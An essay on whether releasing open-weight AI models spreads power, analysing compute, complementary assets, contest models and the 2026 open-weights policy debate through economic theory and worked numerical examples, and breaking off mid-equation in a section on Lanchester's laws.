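# Open Weights and Countervailing Power: What Compute, Know-How, Robots, Data and Capital Decide

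## What open weights give, and what they leave out

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights, a fairly short program and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers also publish their training code and data, but many don't. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and customers send in requests and pay for the answers. Supporters of open weights often argue that publishing them spreads power over AI more widely. Whether it does depends on what else people need to make much use of a model, and on who has those things.

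A university group with one server of eight AI chips and a company with a million of the same chips can download the same open model. Because the weights are identical, both get equally good answers to the same question, but the company can ask 125,000 times as many questions. This comparison assumes that the company has no better model, though the best closed models tend to be ahead of open ones.

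Running a trained model is called inference. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and each token takes some computation. A copy is one running instance of the model, for example an agent working on one task. Serving software processes many requests at once with a single loaded set of weights, so one server can run many copies. If the group's server can run 50 copies, the company can run 6.25 million. The 50 is an invented figure, but the ratio of 125,000 to 1 holds for any other. The group's server would need 125,000 days, or about 342 years, to do what the company's chips can do in one day.

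The memory needed to hold a model's weights sets the minimum hardware for running it. A trillion parameters, or individual weights, take up 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits (half a byte) each, a common compressed format, and 2,000 GB at 16 bits. The chips also need working memory for the intermediate results of every conversation in progress, and this grows with the number and length of those conversations. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts often use as a unit of computing capacity, has 80 GB of memory. A standard server with eight of them has 640 GB, enough to hold the 4-bit model with 140 GB left over.

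The largest open models no longer fit on that server. Gupta, a technology blogger, puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 1,400 GB, which would fill eighteen H100s and in practice require three servers. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, at 288 GB each, has about 2,300 GB, so the university group can load Kimi K3 on one machine if it has bought recently.

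Kimi K3 contains 896 "experts", blocks of weights that take on different parts of the work, and uses 16 of them, under 2 per cent, for any one token. Each token therefore takes far less computation than the model's total size suggests. This does little to reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use a different 16, so all 896 have to be within quick reach. Running even one copy at a useful speed therefore takes enough memory for the whole model. An ordinary laptop doesn't have that much, and could run the model only by leaving most of the weights on slow storage and taking a long time over each answer. A hospital or a mid-sized firm can afford the memory. How many more copies it can run depends on how much more hardware it has.

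### Checking an actor and competing with it

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith introduced the idea of countervailing power in *American Capitalism* (1952). Economists had mostly looked to competitors to restrain big firms. Galbraith observed that in many American industries a handful of firms had stopped competing hard on price, but they could not charge whatever they liked because they faced someone strong on the other side of the market. Large retail chains bargained down the prices of the manufacturers that supplied them. Trade unions grew strongest where employers were biggest, as in steel and cars.

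A competitor limits a firm by offering its customers a substitute, so it has to do roughly what the firm does at roughly the same cost. A countervailing actor has to be able to refuse, delay, expose or hold out, which can take a great deal of strength, but seldom the same kind or amount as competing. For example, a steelworkers' union can put pressure on a steel company without making steel, and Sears, Roebuck did not have to become a tyre maker to get cheap tyres.

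Open weights could help in either way. A start-up can compete with the company by selling access to a downloaded model. A hospital can run the model on its own server and turn down a supplier's price rise without competing with anyone. A newspaper can use the same model to go through the leaked accounts of a company that would never have sold it access. Galbraith's reservations about countervailing power also apply to open weights. He did not think that it appeared wherever people needed it, and he wanted governments to help weak groups to organise. He also thought it worked badly when demand ran ahead of supply, since a seller with a queue of buyers can ignore any one of them. Buyers trying to rent scarce chips are in this position. George Stigler, a critic of the theory, objected in 1954 that Galbraith had not shown why two strong parties would pass their gains on to the public instead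 of dividing them.

A holder needs more than the file for either purpose. Economists, following David Teece, call the rest complementary assets, meaning the things other than an innovation that someone needs to get value or power from it. One is inference compute. Another is engineering, which includes the skill to serve a model quickly and cheaply and the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and checks so that it can carry out a task. Physical work needs robots. Data matters when a task depends on facts that the training text did not contain, such as a bank's transactions or a factory's fault records. Capital buys all of these, and a holder with more capital can also run at a loss for longer than its rivals. Some of these assets spread more easily than others, because people can publish a good scaffold as easily as weights but must obtain chips physically.

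### The dispute of summer 2026

Kimi K3 made this a public dispute. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the model nearly matched the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models. Microsoft organised a letter defending open models, dated 24 July. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatory companies, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, signed only later.

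Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. It argues that open weights widen access, because a start-up or a university can build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every small task. It also argues that they promote competition among model developers and in chips, cloud services and applications, which stops the gains of AI from collecting in a few hands. Its argument closest to Galbraith's is about control, since a customer that can run the model itself keeps its own data and cannot be locked in to one provider. The paper adds that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

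The signatories also ask policymakers to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. Asking for these complementary assets suggests that they do not expect open weights to be enough on their own, but they do not estimate how much compute would be needed. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft sell chips or rent them out, so they stand to gain when more people run open models, whether or not power becomes more widely distributed.

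In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, gives resources a more central role. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may do advanced research and what they may study. He notes that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the universities that produced many of the founding ideas can barely get access to the systems built on them. He wants a research commons modelled on the early internet, whose designers kept its protocols open to all. It would have frontier-scale compute, the best models, top talent, and public and philanthropic money. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards ideas those laboratories overlook.

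The internet is an awkward precedent for his argument. Its protocols ran on almost any machine, and people with small machines lost little, but a few very large companies still grew up on top of those protocols.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July it published a post in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open weights. He wrote that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good because "they don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them". Compute is a large exception. Part of what economists mean by a public good is that one person's use leaves no less of it for anybody else. This is true of a downloaded file but not of the chips needed to run it, because a chip that is busy with one person's work is not available for another's.

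Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, give customers control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He disputed the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to build or helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly make a weapon from common materials, while a defence took years. Instead of a ban, he proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's output), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

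He addressed the question of power directly in August, in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, summarises Baker's position as a choice between leaving a dangerous technology with a few companies and politicians and spreading it as widely as possible. Baker preferred the second, arguing that trusting people with absolute power to be kind has rarely gone well. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* gives a milder version of the argument, that concentrating powerful AI could be more dangerous than distributing it.

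Amodei replied on X on 15 August that this was a false choice. He wrote that AI structurally tends to concentrate power because of "the extreme implications of the scaling laws", the patterns by which models improve as developers use more compute and data to train them. Open weights, he wrote, "help some", but they "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", by which he meant roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the hardware suppliers. He proposed relying on institutions, which he compared to courts that can protect the weak against the strong, and he favoured rules that bind the largest developers but exempt small ones.

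Amodei gave no figures, and his argument has a gap. The best-known scaling laws describe training, and once a developer publishes the weights, everyone has the result of that training, however much it cost. The conclusion that whoever has more chips still has more power requires a further claim, either that running the same model more yields much more power or that the chip owners will soon train a better one. The second claim is plausible, but only the first applies to two parties with the same weights, because the second concerns who holds the next model.

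His critics did not challenge him on this point. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, replied in a string of posts, mostly about regulation, arguing that a licensing agency would create queues and handicap the United States against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, quotes his summary that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". By TechFeed's account, Baker considered the matter settled because nearly every major company except Anthropic had backed open models. That support shows how isolated Anthropic was, but not whether open weights would leave power with the owners of chips.

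Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had a more substantial reason for optimism. He compared AI to the printing press and the internet, which made people smarter by giving them knowledge, and said that societies need a variety of AI systems for the same reason they need a variety of media. In June, at a trade fair in Paris, he had used the comparison to argue against American limits on the distribution of Anthropic's strongest models. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." Someone who owns a thousand copies of a book learns no more from it than someone who owns one. If the same is true of models, Amodei's point about chips is much weaker.

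Scott Alexander, who describes himself as neutral on open weights, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that owning a model outright could be the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". A yeoman had enough land to live without a lord's permission, but far too little to rival him. Alexander also recalls that when OpenAI first planned to be open, he and others assumed that anyone with the model could become a frontier laboratory. He now thinks people with open weights can use a model but cannot improve on it as the laboratories do.

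### Quality and scale

The quality view holds that AI power comes mainly from how good a model is, so equal weights go far towards equal power. Much valuable work needs one good answer, such as a correct diagnosis or the clause that makes a contract unenforceable. A second opinion helps, but thousands more add little. Someone with no lawyer gains more from getting an excellent one than a firm with a thousand excellent lawyers gains from getting a thousand more. People who hold this view should expect the gains from extra inference compute to flatten early, and a defender on a modest budget to hold out against a richer attacker who uses the same model. They should also expect incumbents to lose some of their hold over customers when strong weights are released, even though nobody's stock of chips has changed.

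On the scale view, a holder's power comes from how much it runs the model. If a model can do a skilled person's work, the owner of a million chips commands a workforce. It can try thousands of approaches to one problem and keep the best, or read every message that a population sends. Publishing the weights makes everyone's workers equally skilled but doesn't change how many each holder has. The absolute gap may even grow. If the university group and the company both download new weights that double each chip's output, the group's 8 chips will do the work that 16 did before, and the company's million chips will do the work of two million. If this view is right, performance should keep climbing as holders spend more on inference, the holder with the bigger budget should win contests between equal models, and profits should move from the makers of models to the owners of chips and data centres.

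Few people hold either view purely. In the post Anthropic published in July, Amodei most feared that an authoritarian state would have better models than America's, which is a concern about quality, but his first remedy was to keep chips from that state.

Much of the disagreement is about parallelizability, which is how far an organiser can split work among many copies of a model and usefully combine the results. A million contracts can be split almost perfectly among a million copies. When the work is a long argument in which each step depends on the one before, the company's extra chips may sit idle or run copies that repeat each other's mistakes. Each view could therefore be right about some kinds of work and wrong about others.

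Even if the scale view is entirely correct, it also doesn't settle whether the group can check the company, because restraining conduct may take much less work than the conduct itself. Auditing a bank, for example, takes far fewer people than running one. But some checks could take more work than what they restrain, such as guarding every computer in a country against intruders.

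## What economic theory predicts when the model is free

Economists' standard framework for explaining who makes money from an invention that rivals can copy comes from a 1986 article by David Teece. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that article, starts with inventors who lost out, including EMI, a British electronics and record company that brought its CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing to use the machine, and EMI was not set up to provide them. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment, had a reputation for service, and could copy the scanner's essential features once it was on the market. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth.

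Teece explains such cases by asking how easily others can copy an invention and who owns the complementary assets needed to sell it. Ease of copying depends partly on the law and partly on the technology. Coca-Cola's syrup formula is easy to protect, while protecting the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning problems, is almost impossible. Teece sorts complementary assets by how closely they are tied to the invention. A generic asset has many uses, like the ordinary factory equipment that makes running shoes. With a specialised asset, either the asset depends on the invention or the invention depends on the asset, but not both. Cospecialised assets depend on each other, as container ships and container ports do.

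An inventor whose product is hard to copy usually profits. It can license the invention or hire the complementary assets if they are generic, and it has time to build or buy them if they are specialised. When copying is easy and the assets are generic, many firms can make the product, and competition should pass most of the gain to customers. When copying is easy but the assets are specialised, their owners are in the strongest position. If established firms have a monopoly over such an asset, Teece thinks they could take all the profit.

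Published weights are about as easy to copy as anything can be, but the AI chips that run them are scarce. Teece's account of bottlenecks fits this case better than his account of generic assets. When an invention is easy to copy and a complement is in fixed supply, he argues, success is likely to depend on controlling the complement. A server is a generic asset, since it can run Kimi K3 today and a different model tomorrow, but Teece expected generic assets to cause little trouble because firms could easily get more of them.

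Bottlenecks also change over time. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) wrote that open-source technology makes it more important to assemble valuable complements. In his example, deep learning, the technique behind today's models, he named large amounts of good training data and a distinctive product as complements, but not chips.

### Six assets and two ways out

In 2024 Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied the framework to AI. They argued that patents and secrecy would not keep capable newcomers out for long, but that a few large firms would still dominate because they controlled the complementary assets. They listed six:

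- the computing environment for training and adapting models
- the capacity to serve a trained model to users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks and metrics
- large amounts of non-public training data
- data network effects, where people's use of a model produces information that improves it

They expected an oligopoly among the makers of general models, with newcomers mostly building applications on top.

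They asked who can build and improve such models, which is a different question from who can use one. Someone who downloads published weights already has what the training chips and data produced. Of the six assets, this person most obviously still needs the capacity to run and serve the model. The others are needed again when the model is out of date and somebody has to train its successor. Azoulay and colleagues made this point about Meta, which was then planning to own 350,000 H100s, worth about $10 billion. They wrote that even if Meta published the weights, it would keep control of the chips and therefore of how it trained later versions.

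One natural experiment bears on this argument. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to its Llama model, someone posted the weights online. Researchers who could never have trained such a model began adapting it at once. By the end of the year, 30 per cent of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or one of its direct descendants. Customers still adopted the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The leak therefore supports both halves of the argument, that firms struggle to keep weights secret and that the leaders can keep their position even when the weights get out.

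Azoulay and colleagues saw two ways to avoid the oligopoly. The first, which they called fractionalisation, was for governments to help smaller users share the assets. For example, a few large research funders could negotiate with the technology giants for computing time and divide it among universities and start-ups. The funders would then have the kind of bargaining power that Galbraith saw in large retail chains. The second was a "rogue" giant that gave its models away for its own reasons, such as attracting talent, weakening rivals or selling services that worked better with a common model. They had Meta in mind but doubted that its commitment would last.

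Several of their assumptions have held up. Kimi K3 shows that secrecy did not keep newcomers out, and training a frontier model still costs far more than most organisations can pay. They were also right to doubt Meta. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) described as even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, because only selected partners could use it through a programming interface. In August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was warning at the same time against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a select few. In October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*).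 At 4 bits each they take up 408 GB, so the university group's older server can hold them. Meta kept its more advanced system, Muse Wonder, to itself (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

*Meta Sparks A Price War*, a 2026 newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that Meta and Google can subsidise their models with advertising revenue, while other laboratories rely on fees and subscriptions.

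Azoulay and colleagues did not foresee that Chinese companies would take over much of the rogue's role. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks Chinese industrial policy is probably the reason, though he stresses how hard it is for outsiders to tell. He observes that open-source programmers mostly donate their time, whereas somebody has to pay for the hardware and energy a model needs. The supply of free models therefore depends on the plans of a few rich sponsors.

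The economist Joshua Gans accepted the emphasis on complementary assets but doubted that anyone could yet name the decisive ones. In the 1990s he and many others expected the telephone companies to win the internet economy because they owned the lines into people's homes. Regulators worked to open up those lines, but by the time they succeeded, Google had won by solving a different problem, which was finding useful information among so much of it. Gans expects AI to follow the same pattern and admits that he does not know what its biggest problem is. This history is a good reason not to assume that chips will always be the bottleneck. It is less reassuring for anyone worried about concentration, since Gans treats it as inevitable that some firm will win.

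### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much a release could matter. Suppose that what an actor gets done is

output = quality × compute^0.7

where quality describes the model and compute is the amount of computing power the actor uses to run it. The exponent sets how quickly extra compute loses its value. At 0.7, an illustrative figure, doubling the compute multiplies output by about 1.6.

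The strong side has a model of quality 1 and 100 units of compute, so its output is 100^0.7, or about 25. The weak side has a model of quality 0.5 and one unit of compute, so its output is 0.5, and the strong side produces about 50 times as much. If the strong side's weights become public, the weak side's output doubles to 1 and the strong side's stays at about 25. The strong side still produces about 25 times as much.

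| Exponent on compute | Gap before release | Gap after release | Increase in compute that would have helped the weak side as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 0.3 | 8-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 10-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.7 | 50-fold | 25-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 1.0 | 200-fold | 100-fold | 2-fold |

Release halves the gap in every row, because the better model is twice as good. The remaining gap depends on the exponent. At 0.1 the two sides are nearly level, which roughly fits the quality view, and at 1.0 the weak side is still 100 times behind. The twofold difference in quality and the hundredfold difference in compute matter equally when the exponent is about 0.15. If the weak side had started with a model only a tenth as good as the other, they would matter equally at 0.5.

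The formula also assumes that a worse model can always make up for its faults by running more, but some jobs require a minimum level of ability. If the old model could not find a certain kind of accounting fraud at all, its owner's output on that job was zero no matter how many chips the owner had. Releasing the better model then cuts the gap on that job from infinite to 25-fold.

A free model can also make chips more expensive. Starting from one unit of compute, a small increase adds output at a rate of 0.35 with the old model and 0.7 with the new one, so the weak side would now pay up to twice as much for it. If the price of compute stayed the same and the weak side could sell all its output at a constant price, it would want about ten times as much compute as before. When thousands of small holders want more compute and the supply of chips is fixed in the short run, the price rises.

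Teece (2018) recounts that Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and used up his profits suing people who copied it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer later remarked that Whitney could have foreseen that his machine would make land more valuable, and bought some. Nvidia is in the position of the landowners. Artzi suggests that the company gains when many firms train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips.

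A better model can also reduce demand for compute. A hospital with a fixed number of scans to read needs 63 per cent less compute once the model is twice as good. Whether chips become more expensive depends on how much extra work people find for the better model.

### When openness is a business strategy

The analysis so far has assumed that an open model is released. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, ask when a profit-seeking developer would choose to release one. Their mathematical model has two periods and three firms. An incumbent developer sets a high or low licence fee and a level of openness. A deployer pays the fee and adapts the incumbent's AI model for its own product. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival AI model at the low fee, and the deployer chooses between them.

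Adapting the incumbent's model to reach product quality Q costs the deployer cQ²/(1 + η), where c is a constant and η is openness. A more open model is cheaper to adapt, so the deployer does more with it and the incumbent earns more in fees. But the entrant learns from whatever the incumbent discloses, and the same η later makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt too. A "data flywheel" protects the incumbent. As the deployer's staff use the incumbent's model, they learn how it behaves and can adapt it more cheaply next time. If k is the strength of this effect and α is the amount of use in the first period, the deployer stays with the incumbent at equal fees whenever kα ≥ η.

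This produces three strategies. With the values Xu and colleagues use for most of their charts, an incumbent whose k is below about 0.19 gives up on the second period, opens its model fully and charges the high fee while it can (Harvest). Between 0.19 and 0.24, it keeps the high fee but cuts openness sharply, from 1.5 to about 0.3, to hold the entrant back (Defend). Above 0.24, it can risk sharing more. It drops to the low fee and raises openness again, to about 1.3 when k is 0.25 (Dominate).

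Xu and colleagues warn of an "openness trap". If a government orders a Dominate firm to open its model fully, the firm knows it will lose the deployer, so it switches to the high fee and the deployer invests less in the first period. Total welfare falls if k is high enough, which with the chart's values means above about 0.257, when the model only allows k up to 0.267. The same order raises welfare considerably throughout the Defend range, because it opens a model that the incumbent was holding back. The trap is therefore a weaker argument against openness rules than its name suggests.

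Government subsidies that pay part of the deployer's licence fee work in a similar way. They make the high fee more profitable for the incumbent, which may then delay its move from Defend to Dominate. In the paper's example, the high fee is 2.5, the low fee 0.8 and the subsidy 0.5. When k is between about 0.180 and 0.187, the deployer pays 2.0 after the subsidy but would have paid 0.8 without it, so the incumbent gains more than the full value of the subsidy. When k is between about 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy instead moves the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, so it opens its model fully and everyone gains.

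Outside those narrow bands, the incumbent keeps its strategy and the deployer benefits. That result depends partly on the assumption that only two fees are possible. A Harvest firm free to set any fee would raise it by half the subsidy. Xu and colleagues recommend paying subsidies only to developers that commit to stable prices and a set level of openness.

Users who download free weights pay no licence fee, so the owners of the chips are more likely than the model's developer to capture a subsidy. If a government hands out computing vouchers while the supply of chips is fixed, much of the money will probably end up in higher rents. Paying for new chips that small users can share avoids some of this.

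The mathematical model treats openness as a single number, so it cannot distinguish publishing weights from publishing training data. The paper does not estimate k for any real firm. It gives Meta's Llama as the textbook case of Dominate, but six months later Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Without a measurement of k, a fall in k is only one of many possible explanations for that change.

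### Renting the missing assets

A small holder does not have to own chips, because cloud companies rent them out. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, with room for its longest conversations, took twelve H100s, which would cost at least $300,000 before adding the servers. The paper noted that renting is often more accessible. Renting also lets people use many chips for a short time. At a constant hourly rate, a newspaper that has to read a leaked archive before an election could rent 8,000 chips for one day for the same price as eight chips for 1,000 days.

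In the worked example, even the strong side has a reason to rent chips out. Its hundredth unit of compute adds only about 0.18 to its output, while a second unit would add more than 0.6 to the weak side's. Both would gain from a rental price between those figures, and if nothing interfered, they would trade until they used equal amounts. The argument depends on diminishing returns. A company with a million separate contracts to read gets as much from its last chip as from its first, so it has no reason to rent that chip out at a low price.

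Teece's conditions for relying on contracts include adequate capacity and a choice of suppliers. When chips are short, rental prices rise and a cloud company may serve its own projects first. Users might all need the same chips on the same day, for example in a political crisis, and they cannot all have them. Some assets, such as a bank's transaction records, can hardly be rented.

Renting computing power is least reliable for customers who want to act as a check on the company they rent from. A newspaper investigating a large cloud company would have to run its model on that company's machines, on those of one of its few competitors, or on its own. A cloud company can refuse a customer or end a contract. Solaiman and colleagues list stable access, privacy and control among the benefits of running a model on one's own hardware, and these matter most to someone who expects a conflict. Teece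 thought that an owner could seldom lock up an essential asset completely without government cooperation. This is reassuring in an ordinary market, but much less so when the government itself is seizing power.

### Profit and coercion

All this theory is about who earns what, and sometimes about whether consumers are better off. Azoulay and colleagues say that innovation does not strictly require many competitors. Four firms that compete hard on price could serve customers well while together holding nearly all the chips. The theory covers little of what would happen if those firms acted together or a government commandeered them.

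Profit can be a poor guide to power. A ministry that uses a free model to monitor every citizen's messages may earn nothing from it. Nvidia profits from each chip it sells, but the buyer normally decides how to use it.

The formula gives a 25-fold gap between the two sides of the worked example, whether they are in a market or a conflict. In a market, the weak side is better off once its output has doubled, whatever the strong side produces. In a conflict, the doubling may be worth nothing if the opponent can still overwhelm the weak side, or it may be enough to uncover the one document that brings the opponent down.

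## Model quality against number of copies in theory

The worked example assumed an exponent of 0.7. When opponents hold the same weights, the actual value of extra copies depends on the kind of problem and on whether the two sides are working separately or against each other.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, which takes its definition from the book. A quality superintelligence can do things that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

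More chips mainly provide the collective kind. They also provide some speed, because an operator can spread one copy over several chips to get each answer sooner, but this soon reaches a limit. Speed is the more flexible advantage. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* points out that someone who works ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately will find it only a bit sooner than one.

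Bostrom argued that numbers cannot always replace quality. Some problems have many interdependent parts and steps that cannot be checked separately, so a group cannot solve them piece by piece. They may also require concepts too deep for any member of the group. He suggested that some scientific breakthroughs and some strategic thinking are like this. A large group might still solve such problems by first making itself more intelligent.

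When both sides have the same weights, this argument favours the smaller one, since a problem beyond the model is beyond all its copies. Suppose each copy has the same independent chance of solving a problem, and people can recognise a correct answer. The company's extra copies then matter most when that chance is small but not zero. If the chance is 10 per cent, the university group's 50 copies will find a solution 99.5 per cent of the time, and the company's 6.25 million can add only half a percentage point. If it is one in 10,000, the group succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time and the company is practically certain to succeed. If it is zero, both fail.

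Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, reached a related conclusion for the US Air Force. He found that running competing projects side by side made the most sense in the early, cheap stages of development and when the technical advance sought was large.

However, copies of one model are not really independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that human groups gain both from dividing the work and from having specialists who know different things. They consider it an open question how far identical models, perhaps with different instructions, can get the second benefit. They agree with Bostrom that running more copies does not make any one of them more intelligent, but they think a large organisation of copies could be much more capable than its members. Bostrom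 called a group of near-identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan", and expected it to avoid the conflicts of purpose that hold large human groups back.

### When users pay for the thinking

So far quality has meant something fixed in the weights. Reasoning models weaken that assumption, because a user can often get a better answer by letting the model work on the question for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, asked what would follow if most further progress came from such spending at the point of use. He offered a rule of thumb for comparing it with pre-training, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from huge amounts of text:

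effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord's rule counts each tenfold increase in inference, or order of magnitude, as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. Using 100 times as much inference on a task therefore counts as 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 orders of magnitude, so the user gets roughly the performance of a model with 10^1.4, or about 25, times as much pre-training. Estimates in the studies Ord drew on range from 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of pre-training per tenfold increase in inference, so the 25 could be as low as 10 or as high as 100. His 0.7 is separate from the exponent in the worked example, which described how much work gets done. Ord's rule converts inference into equivalent pre-training but doesn't measure the practical value of either.

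Anyone who downloads a model gets the benefit of its pre-training free, but when ability comes from inference, each user pays for it on every task. Ord concludes that open weights would then be less useful to the people who download them, less dangerous if misused, and less important strategically. Stealing a closed model's weights would also be less worthwhile. He also notes that for a while everyone could get the same quality of AI for a dollar a day, but now richer users can buy better answers.

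Ord gives two reasons not to apply the rule everywhere. First, many methods of using more inference reach a plateau. Someone who gave an old model 100,000 times its usual compute might be unable to use most of it, and raising the plateau takes substantial work by scientists and engineers. Second, the benefit of extra inference depends on the task. It helps most with mathematics and programming, where a user can check the result objectively, and with work that takes people a long time. It may hardly help at all with questions that people answer by intuition.

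Both caveats leave the smaller holder better off than the rule implies. If a method stops improving at 1,000 times the normal amount of inference, and the university group can run that much, the company cannot get a better answer to the same question with the same method. The group can also choose its questions. A company that divides a million chips equally among 125,000 problems gives each one eight chips, which is what the group has for a single problem.

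Developers can also use inference during training, which has a different effect on open weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained by having it play itself. At each move, the program searched through possible continuations, running its neural network thousands of times. DeepMind repeatedly trained the network to predict the results of these searches. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the final network scored 3,055 without any search, about the level of a human professional. With search, it scored 5,185, far above any human player. If DeepMind had published the network, users would have received much of the benefit of the earlier searching without repeating it, but they would still have needed their own compute to search during play and reach the higher score.

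### Contests between unequal sides

A hospital that wants a correct diagnosis can be satisfied with its own results, however many copies anyone else runs. In a contest, only relative performance matters. Economists often describe contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbying:

chance that side 1 wins = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

C₁ and C₂ are the resources of the two sides, here their inference compute, and m measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. When m is zero, the contest is a coin toss. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, who reviewed the theory behind such formulas, note that economists apply them to tournaments, sport and armed conflict as well as lobbying. With equal weights, the weaker side's chances are:

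| Decisiveness (m) | Outnumbered 10 to 1 | Outnumbered 100 to 1 | Outnumbered 125,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.0008% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% | practically zero |

The row for m = 1 follows from counting attempts. Suppose one side makes a single attempt at a design, the other makes 100 with the same model, and the best design wins. Each of the 101 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the side with one attempt wins one contest in 101 on average. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) expresses the same result on the Elo scale, where independent attempts gain 400 points, equivalent to odds of ten to one, for every tenfold increase in tokens. The agents tested in that paper eventually gained points no faster than this.

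Extra computing is more decisive in Go. AlphaGo Zero with search was rated 2,130 points above the same network without it, which implies odds of about 210,000 to one. If the search consulted the network between 1,000 and 10,000 times a move, m was somewhere between 1.3 and 1.8. The odds are an extrapolation, since nobody plays enough games to observe such rare upsets, but they show that players with equal weights can be very unevenly matched when one puts extra computing into a well-directed search. Extra computing is probably much less decisive in a lawsuit, where a good argument and strong facts may win even if the other side has produced a hundred times as many drafts.

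The worked example ended with a 25-fold gap in output. If each side's chance of winning a conflict is proportional to its output, m is 0.7, and publishing the better weights raises the weak side's chance from about 2 per cent to about 4. This increase is little help to someone who has to win a particular contest, but small chances can be enough for someone who needs to win only one of many. A newspaper with a 1 per cent chance of exposing each of 100 abuses has a 63 per cent chance of exposing at least one, if the cases are independent and it is outnumbered by the same ratio in each.

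Cheaper computing helps with fixed tasks more than with contests. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs 100 times what the university group can afford comes within its budget in a little over three years. But in Tullock's formula, the group's chances depend only on the ratio of its computing to its opponent's, so they don't improve if lower prices let both sides increase their computing by the same factor.

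In some contests the group's chance of winning would even fall. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared Tullock's formula with one in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' resources. Suppose one side has one unit of resources and the other has three, and each unit of difference multiplies the stronger side's odds by 2.7. The weaker side wins 12 per cent of the time. If both sides double their resources, the difference grows from two units to four and the weaker side's chance falls to 2 per cent. Under Tullock's formula with m = 1, its chance would be 25 per cent both before and after the doubling. Hirshleifer thought the difference formula fitted military experience better.

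Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer writing during the First World War, modelled how fighting wears armies down. His linear law describes fights in which each soldier can face only one enemy at a time, so the larger army's spare soldiers have to wait. An army's strength is then its quality multiplied by its numbers, so a side outnumbered ten to one needs fighters ten times as good to be evenly matched.

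The square law applies when everyone can fire at anyone. If A and B are the numbers on each side, and a and b are the rates at which one fighter on each side puts enemies out of action, then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

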